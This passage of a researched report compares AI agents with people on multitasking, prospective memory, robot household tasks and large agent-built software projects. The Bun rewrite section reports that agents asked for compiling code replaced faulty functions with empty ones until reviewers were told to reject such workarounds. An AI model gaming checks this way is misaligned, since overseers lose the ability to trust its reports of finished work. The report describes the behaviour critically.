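| Model | Reminds the user | Reminds the user when the message also contains another request | Keeps quiet when the danger has passed |
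|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.9% | 22.3% | 82.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.4% | 36.7% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3-235B with reasoning | 92.8% | 64.1% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 89.8% | 64.6% | 42.9% |
| GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort | 98.2% | 91.6% | 43.9% |

Every model was less likely to give the reminder when the same message contained another request. But when Zhang and colleagues asked directly where the cello was, the leading models answered correctly about 98% of the time, even after 100,000 tokens of conversation. The models could recall the fact but had difficulty bringing it up at the right moment without being asked.

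Reasoning nearly removed the effect in GPT-5.2, but the model also gave a needless reminder in more than half of the cases where the danger had passed. A needless reminder about a cello is harmless, but an agent that rebooks a flight unnecessarily can cost hundreds of euros. GPT-5.2's success rate with a second request also fell in longer conversations, from 91.6% with about 2,500 tokens of history to 78.3% with 40,000. GPT-5.2 was the most recent model in these tests, so newer ones may do better.

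The drop only loosely resembles the effect of switching tasks in people. In the laboratory, people mostly lose a fraction of a second and still do the right task, while these models answer the new request and leave out the earlier one. The models are more like an office worker who takes a phone call while writing a letter and never returns to it.

### Keeping a list of intentions

An agent can do better if its harness manages intentions separately. Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, built a system called Pro-Memory that records each of the agent's intentions with the message it came from. It keeps the intention until the agent has acted on it or the user has withdrawn it. When something new happens, Pro-Memory decides whether to act, look for more information or wait. It then compares its proposal with what the agent was going to do anyway, and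 removes a one-time intention after the agent has acted on it.

In one case, the agent had to call an insurance office at a set time, but the user later cancelled the call. Pro-Memory waited through several related messages, deleted the intention after the cancellation, and did nothing at the set time. A system that only searched for related memories proposed the call too early, and again after the user had cancelled it.

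Bei and colleagues tested Pro-Memory on PM-Bench with reasoning switched off. The strongest competing system has a separate memory agent that watches the work and gives reminders.

| Model | No memory system | Separate memory agent | Pro-Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.2% | 72.7% | 76.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.6% | 64.8% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o | 47.8% | 69.1% | 70.1% |

Most of the gain over an agent with no memory system also appeared with the separate memory agent. The results for the two Claude models are also harder to interpret because Pro-Memory received feedback from the test's scorer after each simulated day and could use it on the following days. A real assistant seldom gets such feedback. GPT-4o gained 22 points on this test without it, so the improvement doesn't depend on the feedback. But GPT-4o's one-point lead over the competing system is too small to mean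 much.

Pro-Memory also made the agents more restrained. Claude Haiku 4.5 took 46 wrong or badly timed actions in the 80 steps without it and 6 with it. Discarding the list after each event lowered the score by only about two points, though the agent could still read the original instructions in its history. For Haiku, replacing the messages linked to each intention with the latest messages lowered the score by more than eight points. Much of the benefit therefore comes from checking the original request before acting, as a careful person does.

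### When the clock keeps running

Time in PM-Bench stops while the agent thinks, so a slow model is at no disadvantage. At work, the phone rings and colleagues reply while a person is thinking. Gaia2 is closer to real work because its simulated clock keeps running.

In the usual loop, the harness gives the model new information only between steps, so an agent may notice a deadline up to a full step late. Suppose an agent has Gaia2's task of ordering a cab after three minutes without a reply, and takes 141 seconds per step, as Tencent's hy4 did on terminal tasks. If it checked the time at the start of each step, it would check at 2 minutes 21 seconds, before the deadline, and next at 4 minutes 42 seconds, so it would order the cab at least 1 minute 42 seconds late. A model that takes ten seconds per step would be at most about ten seconds late, even if it reasoned less well.

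A harness can reduce this delay with a timer that starts a new step at the right moment. But the agent has to set the timer, which again requires prospective memory. New information that arrives during the work can also disrupt the agent's current task, as the small drop in Async-RBench suggests.

People have a different weakness. After a phone call, they may have forgotten what they were writing before it. They can hear the phone while they write, though, and the laboratory delays suggest that they can switch to a simple new task within a second.

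### One person or three copies

An agent doesn't have to switch between tasks, because its user can start a copy for each one. Each copy has its own context window, with no unrelated requests in it. But the copies know about one another's work only if someone has written it down where they can read it. A person who does all three tasks loses some efficiency by switching, but at 15:00 she usually remembers what she promised at 14:00.

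Suppose the manager who is going to Vienna needs three things done. Copy A books her trip, copy B arranges a phone call with a customer, and copy C sets up a meeting with two colleagues to review a report. All three use her calendar, which is empty on Monday afternoon.

| Time | Action | Monday afternoon in the calendar |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | All three copies read the calendar | Empty |
| 9:03 | A buys a flight, for which she must leave the office at 14:00 | Empty |
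| 9:04 | B offers the customer a call at 15:00 | Empty |
| 9:05 | C invites the colleagues to a meeting at 14:00 | Empty |
| 9:06 | A enters the journey | Travel from 14:00 |
| 9:10 | Everyone accepts, and B and C enter the call and the meeting | Travel, call and meeting overlap |

Each copy has done its own task correctly and would pass a test of it, but together they have sent the manager to the airport during two appointments. If a person needs 40 minutes for each task and switches 12 times, taking a minute to find her place after each switch, she finishes in 132 minutes. The copies finish in 10, but somebody then has to apologize to a customer or pay for another flight.

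Such clashes become likely quickly. If k copies each choose one of m free hours at random, without seeing the others' choices, the chance that no two choose the same hour is

P = (1 − 1/m) × (1 − 2/m) × … × (1 − (k − 1)/m)

If three copies of a model each pick one of eight free hours at random, the chance that no two pick the same hour is 7/8 × 6/8, or 66%, so there is a clash about a third of the time. With ten copies and a 40-hour week, the chance of a clash is 71%. Real choices are not random, which can make clashes more likely. For example, copies of one model that all take the earliest free hour will always clash.

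Before promising anything, each copy could instead make a provisional booking in a calendar that refuses overlapping entries. In the example, A would reserve the time from 14:00 before buying the flight, and B and C would have to look for another time. This works only if every copy reserves first, because the calendar can reject an entry but can't cancel a ticket that a copy has already bought.

An accurate record of the task helps agents less when they only read it than when software also applies it. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) gave agents a purchasing project in which the user asked for steps out of order, cancelled some and mentioned finished ones again. The agent had to carry out each permitted step exactly once. Without reasoning at each turn, Qwen3-235B got 38% of projects entirely right when it had only the conversation.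 An exact checklist of what was done, blocked or cancelled raised this to 55%. The figure was 84% when software spelled out for the agent at each turn what the checklist implied, and 98% when the software also rejected forbidden steps.

In one exchange, the user mentioned a finished step again without asking for it to be redone. The agent noted that the checklist marked the step as done, but repeated it anyway. These differences shrank when the model could reason at each turn, so stronger models may need less control. Refusals also help only when software can reliably determine what is forbidden. On PM-Bench, where somebody has to judge whether a message makes a task due, Zhang, Kweon and Han found that showing the agent the record worked at least as well as enforcement.

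A calendar also leaves out most of what a person would know. When the client moves the Vienna meeting to Wednesday, A moves the journey to Tuesday afternoon and finds that B has scheduled the customer for that time. The entry doesn't show that the customer has already rescheduled twice, or that the colleagues would be happy to meet on Thursday. B and C have this information in their own histories. The manager would remember it, or at least know whom to ask.

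The user could also give all three tasks to one agent, which would then have all the information in one history. But the run would be longer, and the models in *TriggerBench* did worse when other requests and a longer conversation came between an intention and the moment to act on it. Three copies are a good choice when the tasks share little, as with three unrelated reports, but a poor one when the tasks all have to fit into the same afternoon.

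### What a fair comparison would need

These studies can't establish whether agents or people are better at multitasking. Liu and Gabriel tested no people, and the switching experiments, office observations and errands involved no agents. The vending-machine simulation gave agents and a person the same overlapping jobs, but its human baseline is a single run.

*Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 people who did arithmetic while an agent filled in a spreadsheet in the background. A small window turned from green to yellow, orange and red as the agent's errors accumulated, and at red the software paused the agent. When people returned to the spreadsheet, they got a summary of what the agent had done. They did better overall with this display than when they worked alone or received the agent's reports as text. The gain came mainly from the spreadsheet, so the experiment is evidence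 about supervising an agent. It did not test how the agent would handle both tasks itself.

A direct comparison would give people and agents the same tasks, information and deadlines. People should be allowed a notebook and a calendar, as at work, because agents have their histories. Each group should also do every task separately. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are its success rates on three tasks done alone, and p₁₂₃ is the rate at which it completes all three together, the cost of multitasking is

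C = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ − p₁₂₃

If a group's success rate on each of the three tasks alone is 90%, the product is 73%. If it completes all three together 60% of the time, multitasking has lowered its success rate by 13 percentage points. Groups should be compared on this drop because one can do better overall just by being better at the separate tasks. The study should test agents both as one agent with all the tasks and as several copies with a shared calendar, and report time and money along with success. It would need about 160 runs per group to distinguish a success rate of 70% from one of 55% with reasonable confidence.

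The errands test could serve as a model for the tasks because it counts omissions and broken rules separately. A computer version could give every person and agent the same errands in the same surroundings. PM-Bench would be easier to start with because Liu and Gabriel have already made a version of their simulated week with buttons and menus that a person can use. A first human baseline would mainly require volunteers.

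## Robots on long household and workplace tasks

Household tasks, like booking a trip, have steps that depend on earlier ones. A robot needs a free hand to open a refrigerator, and it has to open the door before it can take food out. It also has to see, grip and carry objects, so it can choose every step correctly and still fail by dropping a spoon.

### How a robot divides a long task

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built by the robotics company Physical Intelligence. If someone asks the robot to clean the kitchen, a planning model uses the camera images to turn the request into a short instruction, such as "open the fridge door". Another model can then generate a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later, for example with the gripper around the handle. An action model converts the instruction, the picture and the camera images into movements. Roboticists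 call a program that chooses movements a policy, or a vision-language-action model if it builds on a model trained on images and text.

The action model predicts 50 commands at a time, which cover only one second on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of them, and then the model predicts again from new images.

The robot also needs a memory, because the same view can call for different actions. A closed refrigerator looks the same before and after the robot has put the milk away. π0.7's action model receives up to six earlier images, taken a second apart. For anything older, the planning model has a list of the instructions it has already given, though the robot may not have completed all of them.

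### Why physical mistakes are harder to undo

A software agent can often restore a file or repeat a failed command from the same starting point. A robot that knocks over a glass has to mop up the water before it can continue, and it can't restore the glass if it broke. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, let an AI agent save and restore the scene while it practiced in a simulator. It couldn't do this during the test, just as it couldn't in a home.

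A failed attempt can also make the next one harder. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics, gives the example of a robot placing a coffee filter on a cup. If one edge of the filter's ring slips below the rim, pressing down again may wedge the ring or move the cup. The robot instead has to lift the filter, align it and lower it again. Even a successful recovery can cause problems later. For example, the robot might pick up a dropped object at an angle that makes it impossible to put down properly.

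A robot may not notice its own mistakes. A computer usually returns an error message when a command fails, but a robot may get no such signal when it fails to grip an object firmly. The agent that Larchenko and colleagues tested had no contact or force sensors, so it had to judge its grip from camera images and the position of its fingers.

Robots also get few examples of how to recover from mistakes. Many policies learn by imitating recordings of people controlling the robot remotely, and developers tend to collect recordings of successful attempts. Robot Learning Collective's *winning behavior 1k challenge* notes that its training data contained only successes. Such data can include examples of picking up a cup but not of what to do after dropping one.

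These are differences of degree. A robot can pick up a dropped vegetable, and a software agent can't take back an e-mail.

### The BEHAVIOR challenge

The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2025), a yearly contest in simulated homes, is the largest controlled test of robots on long tasks. The 2025 contest had 50 household tasks, from turning on a radio to cooking a hot dog. A simulated robot with two arms, three cameras and a mobile base has to move between rooms and handle several objects. The organizers supplied 200 recordings of people doing each task by remote control. These recordings averaged 6.6 minutes overall and 14 minutes for the longest tasks, according to *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025).

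Each task has a list of goal conditions. A run gets a Q-score of 1 if it meets all of them within the time limit. Otherwise, its Q-score is the share of conditions it met. The contest ranks teams by their average Q-score.

The winner of the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, an independent group called the Robot Learning Collective, fully completed 12.4% of its runs. The *Challenge Leaderboard* lists 18 entries for that year, five of which never completed a task.

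The organizers of the BEHAVIOR Challenge added 50 tasks and four homes for 2026. He, Ye and colleagues, who came second, list the official results and the differences between the two years in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026).

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 | 100 |
| Simulated homes | 3 | 7 |
| Average human time by remote control | 6 min 37 s | 5 min 52 s |
| Time limit | 2 times the human average for the task | 1.5 times the human average for the task |
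| Hidden test runs per task | 10 | 20 |
| Winner's full completion | 12.4% | 48.2% |
| Winner's average Q-score | 0.260 | 0.683 |

The winner's completion rate nearly quadrupled in a year, and most of the gain is probably real progress. In their own tests from the public starting positions, He and colleagues' system completed 38.1% of runs on the 50 tasks from 2025. The 2025 winner had completed 11.2% on the public set with a longer time limit. The new tasks were only a little easier for He and colleagues' system, which completed 43.8% of them.

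The 2026 ranking is also less likely to reflect luck. Each finalist had 2,000 hidden runs, and the winner completed about 140 more than the runner-up. In 2025, each finalist had 500 hidden runs, and the top two teams differed by about five completed runs.

Hidden tests matter because teams can tune their systems to the public ones. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* reports that a system called A²-MEAS fully completed 45.4% of the public runs. An entry based on the same method completed 32.0% in the official hidden test. The submitted version may have differed from the one in the paper, so tuning may not explain the whole gap. He and colleagues got nearly the same result in their own tests (40.9%) as in the official one (41.2%).

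The contest is easier than a real home in two ways. Developers train on 200 recordings of every task in the test, so the robots face familiar chores with new starting positions. The simulation also pauses while the model computes, whereas a real home would keep changing. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) allows an average of one second of real time for each simulation step, with 30 steps per simulated second, so a robot could take half a minute to compute each second of movement.

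### What still goes wrong

Larchenko and colleagues won in 2025 and came ninth in 2026 with an improved version of the same system. They watched failed runs from both years on ten tasks and labelled the causes by hand. Full completion on these tasks rose from 20% to 36%.

The robot got much better at doing things in the right order. Failures from a wrong sequence fell from 13.0 to 6.7 (a run with two causes counts as half for each), and falls decreased from 7.2 to 4.5. Failures of dexterity, mostly inaccurate grasping and placing, stayed at about 30 and made up roughly half of the failures in 2026. They did not decrease partly because more runs now get far enough to reach the difficult movements. The people who built the system labeled the causes, and another team might have divided them differently.

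This differs from HORIZON's tests with simulated robot arms, where planning errors dominated because the model had to write out every movement in advance. Robots that look again after each short movement seem to be limited more by how well they handle objects than by planning.

Some of the remaining sequence errors are typical of interdependent tasks. In one task, the policy sometimes picked up books before putting the storage box in place. A robot may also arrive at a refrigerator with both hands full and be unable to open it, because the people in the recordings had always opened it before their hands were full.

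Small changes in the surroundings can make a policy fail. Larchenko and colleagues' system averaged a Q-score of 0.757 for cooking bacon in 2025, but scored zero in 2026. In seven of the ten test runs, the tray of bacon was on a refrigerator shelf about 41 centimeters lower than in any training recording. The robot also failed in the other three runs, so the lower shelf was not the only cause.

Better tracking of the robot's progress improved results only slightly, if at all. He and colleagues trained a separate model to estimate from recent images which stage of the task the robot had reached. Their system completed 26.9% of tasks with these estimates and 25.2% when it judged the stage from elapsed time alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Both versions had some information about the stage, so the experiment doesn't show how much such information helps.

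### Teaching a robot to recover

A single failed grasp ended many of Larchenko and colleagues' runs, so they tried to teach the robot to recover. They restored the simulation to the moment of failure and generated examples of how to continue. This raised the success rate of a policy trained only to turn on a radio from about 50% to 60–75%. Human corrections on a coffee-station task raised the average Q-score from 0.267 to 0.367, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Preparing such examples for 100 tasks would have taken too long.

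The final policy recovered from some mistakes without having been taught how. For instance, it picked up a beetroot it had dropped and continued the task. Larchenko and colleagues think that training on 100 tasks gave the policy a wider range of actions.

They also tried having one AI model watch the robot and another briefly take over when the robot got stuck. GPT-6 Astra solved every short recovery exercise, lasting 15 to 30 seconds each. But on complete tasks, they found no improvement they could attribute to these takeovers. On two tasks that involved attaching parts, all eight runs scored zero because, after each recovery, Astra handed control back to a policy that could not make the precise movement the task required.

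### A language model at the controls

Astra did much better when it controlled the robot from start to finish. Larchenko and colleagues first had it practice each task in the simulator, where it wrote notes and short programs for the difficult parts. In the test, it received camera images with depth measurements and sent the robot one goal at a time, such as a gripper position. A conventional controller turned each goal into movements.

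Astra's average Q-score on 14 tasks was 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the team's trained policy. The comparison favours Astra, because the team chose tasks on which the policy was weak and Astra had usually done better in trials. In a separate check with new room layouts after practice, Astra succeeded on the first attempt in 8 of 17 cases.

He and colleagues cite a broader test by another group, in which Astra attempted each of the 100 tasks once and completed 37%. This is close to He and colleagues' own 41%, and the difference is within the margin of error for 100 runs, about nine percentage points either way. A general-purpose language model can apparently match some of the best specialized robot policies in this simulation if it has time to study the tasks first.

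However, it is slow and expensive. Larchenko and colleagues' runs took a median of 38 minutes, about 17 times as long as the simulated events, and cost tens of dollars each. In the 100-task test, preparation and the run together averaged more than 400 minutes and 70 million tokens per task.

In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the robotics company Galbot concludes that Astra is better at making decisions about a task than at physical control. Astra followed 92% of navigation instructions and found 82% of the objects it searched for, although it took long detours. When it shared control with a trained policy on tasks that combine moving around with handling objects, the success rate was 38.7%. It also struggled to coordinate the fingers of a robot hand.

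### Trials with real robots

Ai and colleagues tested the model π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. In 14 scenarios, the robot had to follow three to six instructions in a row, such as tidying up items or wiping up a spill. π0.7 clearly outperformed its predecessors, π0.5 and π0.6.

These scores give partial credit, measuring the share of individual instructions that the robot followed. If the robot had an independent 90% chance of following each instruction, it would complete only 53% of six-instruction sequences.

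Across the experiments, success rates were often above 90% on tasks from the training data and between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. Ai and colleagues admit they can't always tell which tasks are really new, because the training data is so large that it may contain something similar. The company also ran these tests itself.

π0.7 can also do some longer jobs that used to need a specialized model. Physical Intelligence had earlier used reinforcement learning to train separate versions of a model called π\*0.6 for making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes. π0.7 had similar success rates on all three jobs and finished more laundry and boxes per hour. Part of this skill comes from the specialists, since π0.7's training data included recordings of their work.

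One experiment has a proper human baseline. Ten experienced operators, with an average of 375 hours of practice, tried to fold shirts by remotely controlling a type of robot they had never used for that task. They succeeded 80.6% of the time, and the model π0.7, which hadn't practiced the task on that robot either, succeeded 80% of the time. This suggests that the model controls the robot about as well as a skilled operator does at first. It is little evidence of how robots compare with people who fold shirts by hand, who would hardly ever fail.

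A²-MEAS tested its action model on 12 tabletop tasks in five household settings, with 20 trials per task. The tasks included storing objects, preparing food and using tools. The model succeeded in 139 of 240 trials (58%), compared with 64 (27%) for π0.5, a model from April 2025.

They also had a robot make filter coffee, which takes about four minutes, and measured how well it recovered from failures at two steps in handling the filter. When the robot simply tried again, it completed one step in 14 of 100 trials and the other in 8. With an added component that used the record of the failed attempt to change the next movement, these figures rose to 94 and 82. If both steps failed in one run and the recoveries were independent, the robot would recover from both about 77% of the time with the component and 1% without it. The trials covered only these two steps and did not measure how often the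 robot made a whole cup of coffee.

In all these trials, the developers tested their own robots. Atreya, Pertsch and Lee (2025) tried a more independent method in *RoboArena*. Evaluators at seven academic institutions compared pairs of policies on real robots, in more than 600 runs, without knowing which policy was which. Atreya and colleagues found that this ranked seven policies more accurately than conventional testing at one site. The policies date from June 2025 or earlier, and a ranking doesn't measure how often even the best policy finishes a job. The method would be well suited to longer tasks, since each institution has different rooms and objects.

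### Questions to ask of a robot video

Robot makers often present their progress in videos, such as Figure's films of humanoid robots running its Helix model. A video of a complete run shows that the robot has done the task once, but viewers would need to know what happened off camera, such as failed attempts, to conclude anything more.

The number of attempts a company made is the most important thing to know about its film of a robot, because a film of the best attempt reflects pass@k (the chance of at least one success in k attempts) rather than the success rate of a single attempt. At the 2025 BEHAVIOR winner's success rate of 12.4%, a robot would have a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. A²-MEAS completed 45.4% of its public runs but succeeded at least once on 88 of the 100 tasks, so its developers could honestly publish films of it completing 88 different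 chores. When He and colleagues picked the best result for each starting position from all their earlier tests, their completion rate rose from 41% to 79.5%. They present the higher figure as an optimistic upper limit, and the contest forbids submitting it.

A company could make its videos far more informative by announcing a series of attempts in advance and showing all of them. Ten successes in a row would be strong evidence that the robot's success rate is above 74%, because a robot with a lower rate would do this less than 5% of the time.

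Viewers also need to know whether a person was helping, which a film may not show. The person may be moving the arms by remote control or only telling the robot what to do next. When π0.7 first loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, a person guided it with spoken steps such as "open the air fryer". Ai and colleagues say that just asking it to cook the potato would not have worked. They later used these instructions to train a planning model, and the robot then did about as well without the person.

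Whether the robot trained in that room and with those objects also matters. The example of the bacon on the lower shelf shows how much can depend on this. A video filmed in a stranger's kitchen is better evidence than one filmed in the company's laboratory, as long as nobody rearranged the kitchen beforehand.

Finally, a video can make a run look shorter than it was. A 38-minute Astra run would last a little over two minutes if the video showed only the simulated events. Cuts can also hide a person putting a dropped object back. A useful caption would give the playback speed, the length of the whole run and the number of times anyone touched the robot or the objects.

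An employer would also need to know, for example, how many jobs the robot finishes per shift, how often someone has to step in and what it breaks. None of the trials above followed a robot through weeks of paid work.

### Minutes and steps compared with software

The best results on BEHAVIOR and OSWorld 2.0 happen to be almost equal, which makes the difference in task length easy to see.

| | BEHAVIOR 2026 winner | Claude Opus 5.5 on OSWorld 2.0 |
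|---|---|---|
| Full completion | 48.2% | 48.7% |
| Human time per task | average 5 min 52 s, by remote control | median about 1.6 hours |
| Parts per task | about 4 stages | about 27 checks |
| Success per part implied by compounding | 84% | 97% |
| Human success rate | unknown | unknown |

At the same completion rate, the desktop tasks take people about 16 times as long as the household tasks. The true gap is probably wider, since people would finish most household tasks much faster by hand than by controlling a robot. The robots' developers also had 200 recordings of every task, an advantage that software benchmarks usually try to prevent.

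The number of parts is harder to compare. Larchenko and colleagues divided the 100 BEHAVIOR tasks into 413 stages, or about four per task, but one stage, such as sorting a group of objects, can include several similar actions. Counting individual movement commands instead would give more than 10,000 per task. Most of these commands don't have to be exactly right, because the robot can correct a slightly wrong movement a moment later.

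The implied success rates are also calculated with the simple compounding formula, whose assumptions neither benchmark meets. The rates are still useful for estimating the effect of better recovery from failures. If the robot could repair half of its failures at each stage, its success rate per stage would rise from 84% to 92%, and it would complete about 70% of the tasks instead of 48%.

Neither benchmark measures how often people fail. The BEHAVIOR recordings include only successful runs, so they show how long remote operators took but not how many attempts failed. The organizers could measure the human failure rate by giving new operators the hidden starting positions and the robots' time limit, and counting every attempt.

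## Large showcase projects and how they were done

Some of the best-known results for software agents come from single large projects. An account of one such project can describe how people and agents did the work, which a benchmark score leaves out, but it doesn't provide a success rate.

### Translating Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun is a toolkit for running, testing and packaging JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a programming language in which programmers must release unused memory themselves. Mistakes in doing so caused leaks and crashes. The compiler for Rust, another language, catches many of these mistakes before the program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days in May. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025,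 and he mostly used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude recorded the decisions in a guide. Agents then worked out how long the program needs each piece of data and recorded this in a second document. Sumner read both documents and tried the process on three of the 1,448 source files before starting on the rest.

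He ran about 50 workflows, which are programs that hand out tasks to agents in a loop. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. The unit of work changed from stage to stage.

| Stage | One unit of work | What revealed mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | A source file | Two reviewing agents |
| Compilation | One of about 100 code packages | The Rust compiler, which reported about 16,000 errors |
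| First runs | A Bun command | Crashes |
| Testing | A test file | Bun's existing test suite |

For each unit, one agent made the change, two looked for faults and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers didn't see the first agent's reasoning, so its arguments couldn't mislead them. One reviewer caught code that the compiler had accepted even though it freed memory another part of the program still needed. Like the two managers of Anthropic's shop, the reviewers ran on the same model as the agent they checked, but they had a clearer standard than the managers because the Rust code had to behave like the Zig original.

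The new code was tested mainly with the test suite, which is written in TypeScript and so could test the Rust version without changes. On one version of Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests containing about 1.39 million individual checks. In two days, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running and accepted the new code once every test passed on all six platforms.

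He spent most of the 11 days watching the workflows and changing their instructions. Two minutes into the main translation run, agents began disrupting one another's unsaved work, so he banned the commands responsible. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, agents replaced faulty functions with empty ones. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours. The person who knew the original program best thus made few manual corrections to the code but many to the process.

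The model use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, but nobody tested this estimate. The $165,000 leaves out his own time and all the work after the merge, when the new code replaced the old.

### What came to light after the merge

By July, Sumner knew of 19 bugs that the translation had introduced, and his team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one check also added a file to a list. Rust leaves such checks out of the finished program, so that program stopped adding the file, though the version developers use for testing still added it.

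Another fault resembles agents' failures of prospective memory. The translated code contained a temporary value of 64, with a comment that a later phase should replace it. No later phase did, and the leftover value lowered the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded that limit, although every test had passed.

About 4% of the Rust code is also in sections marked "unsafe", where the compiler can't guarantee that the program uses memory correctly. Even so, the new version fixes 128 bugs that Sumner's team could reproduce in the old one. Prisma, a company that runs a cloud service on Bun, repeated a memory leak test. The old version used more than 900 megabytes of memory after about 96 rounds, while the new one peaked at about 118 megabytes over 4,096 rounds. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has used the Rust version since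 June. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, confirmed this by finding the names of Rust files inside the installed program.

Users waited much longer than 11 days for a stable release. *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* (Piirainen) lists a series of missed dates, beginning with 7 July. The release came on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026, *Bun 1.4*). It also added many features, so the translation may account for only part of the delay. Updates fixed another 202 issues in September, according to Bun, and 166 in October (Sumner, 2026, *Bun v1.4.3*). Bun had many open issues before the translation, so these totals don't measure how many faults the translation caused.

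### A C compiler by 16 agents

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a February 2026 project in which Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler from scratch. A compiler is a program that turns source code into instructions for a processor. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the copies wrote 100,000 lines of code. Their compiler can compile Linux for three types of processor and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. Using the model cost just under $20,000.

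Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the agents' environment. The agents chose their own tasks, claiming each one by writing a file the others could see. This worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing. But compiling Linux was one large task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes.

Carlini used GCC, an established compiler, to split the task of compiling Linux into many smaller ones. He compiled most of the Linux files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting system failed, the fault was in the files the new compiler had handled, and the agents could narrow it down further. Each agent could then work on a different bug. The method required a compiler that already worked.

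The new compiler still calls GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, because the code it generates for that step takes up over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. Its tools for assembling the final program were still buggy, and the demonstration video used GCC's instead. The programs it compiles are less efficient than those GCC produces even with optimizations off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these defects, but new features and repairs often broke what already worked. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created some of the most widely used compiler software, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

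### Cursor's browser

The company Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, tried a much larger group of agents. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin reports that hundreds of agents wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser in close to a week. Willison (2026) interviewed Lin for *Wilson Lin on FastRender* and reports that the number of agents peaked at about 2,000 and that nobody could steer a run after it began.

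Cursor needed several attempts to organize the agents. When they claimed tasks in a shared file, 20 agents got about as much done as two or three, because they held on to their claims for too long. With no one in charge, they also avoided hard tasks. In the final arrangement, some agents planned, others carried out single tasks, and a judge decided after each cycle whether to continue. Lin gave the agents the official web specifications and had them compare screenshots with a reference image.

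Cursor published the code but did not identify a version that worked. The developer embedding-shapes tried to build it two days later, got 34 errors, and could not find a version among the last 100 that compiled cleanly (*Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, 2026). Lin told Willison that the agents were allowed to introduce small errors because making every change compile would have slowed the whole group. That rule is sensible during the work, but a company should produce a version that others can run before it presents the result.

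Willison tried the browser within days and found obvious display faults, though pages were legible and mostly correct. The agents had disabled JavaScript because their engine for it was unfinished. They had also used existing software for parts of the page layout, although Cursor described the browser as built from scratch. Lin had never specified which parts the agents should write themselves, and he did not intend the browser as a product.

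| | Bun translation | C compiler | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 11 days | 2 weeks | about 1 week |
| Agents at once | 64 | 16 | about 2,000 at the peak |
| Code | 535,496 lines translated | 100,000 lines written | over 1 million lines written |
| Model cost | about $165,000 | just under $20,000 | no figure, "trillions of tokens" |
| Main check | Bun's test suite | compiler tests and GCC | web specifications and reference images |
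| Result | all tests passed, 19 faults found later | 99% on most test suites, still needs GCC | simple pages, no JavaScript |

The amount of code is a poor measure of what a project achieved. Willison (2026) reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that embedding-shapes, after criticizing Cursor, built a basic browser with a single agent in three days. It has 20,000 lines of code and relies on the operating system to draw text and images. Nobody has compared it with Cursor's browser feature by feature, but it can display web pages with a fiftieth of the code.

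### Methods that keep a long run going

The agents in these projects kept important information in files, so no project depended on one agent remembering everything for a week. Each of Carlini's sessions began in a fresh environment, where the agent first read notes on the current state of the project. An agent stuck on a bug would often list the approaches that had failed so that the next agent wouldn't repeat them. Sumner's guides instead kept 64 agents consistent by answering questions that each might have settled differently. But the forgotten value of 64 in Bun shows that writing down an intention is not enough if nothing prompts an agent to act on it.

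A single agent can also continue by compacting its history, but it may lose an instruction in the process. A fresh agent started on a separate part doesn't carry over a long history. It also doesn't see earlier mistakes, and in the running-sum experiment, seeing such mistakes made new ones more likely. Lin found that his agents still needed periodic fresh starts to stop them from drifting off the task or fixating on one approach.

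Tests matter most because they keep correcting the agents, and good ones do so without relying on the agents' own judgement. Carlini warns that the tests must be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem. His tests printed only a few lines, to avoid filling the context window, and saved the details in a file. Agents would otherwise spend hours running tests, so he added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Late in the project, when new features began to break old ones, he set up automatic checks on every change.

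These methods plausibly help, and all three teams arrived at versions of them. But no team reports repeating a project with one method removed, so their accounts don't show how much each method contributed.

### Two research questions without an answer key

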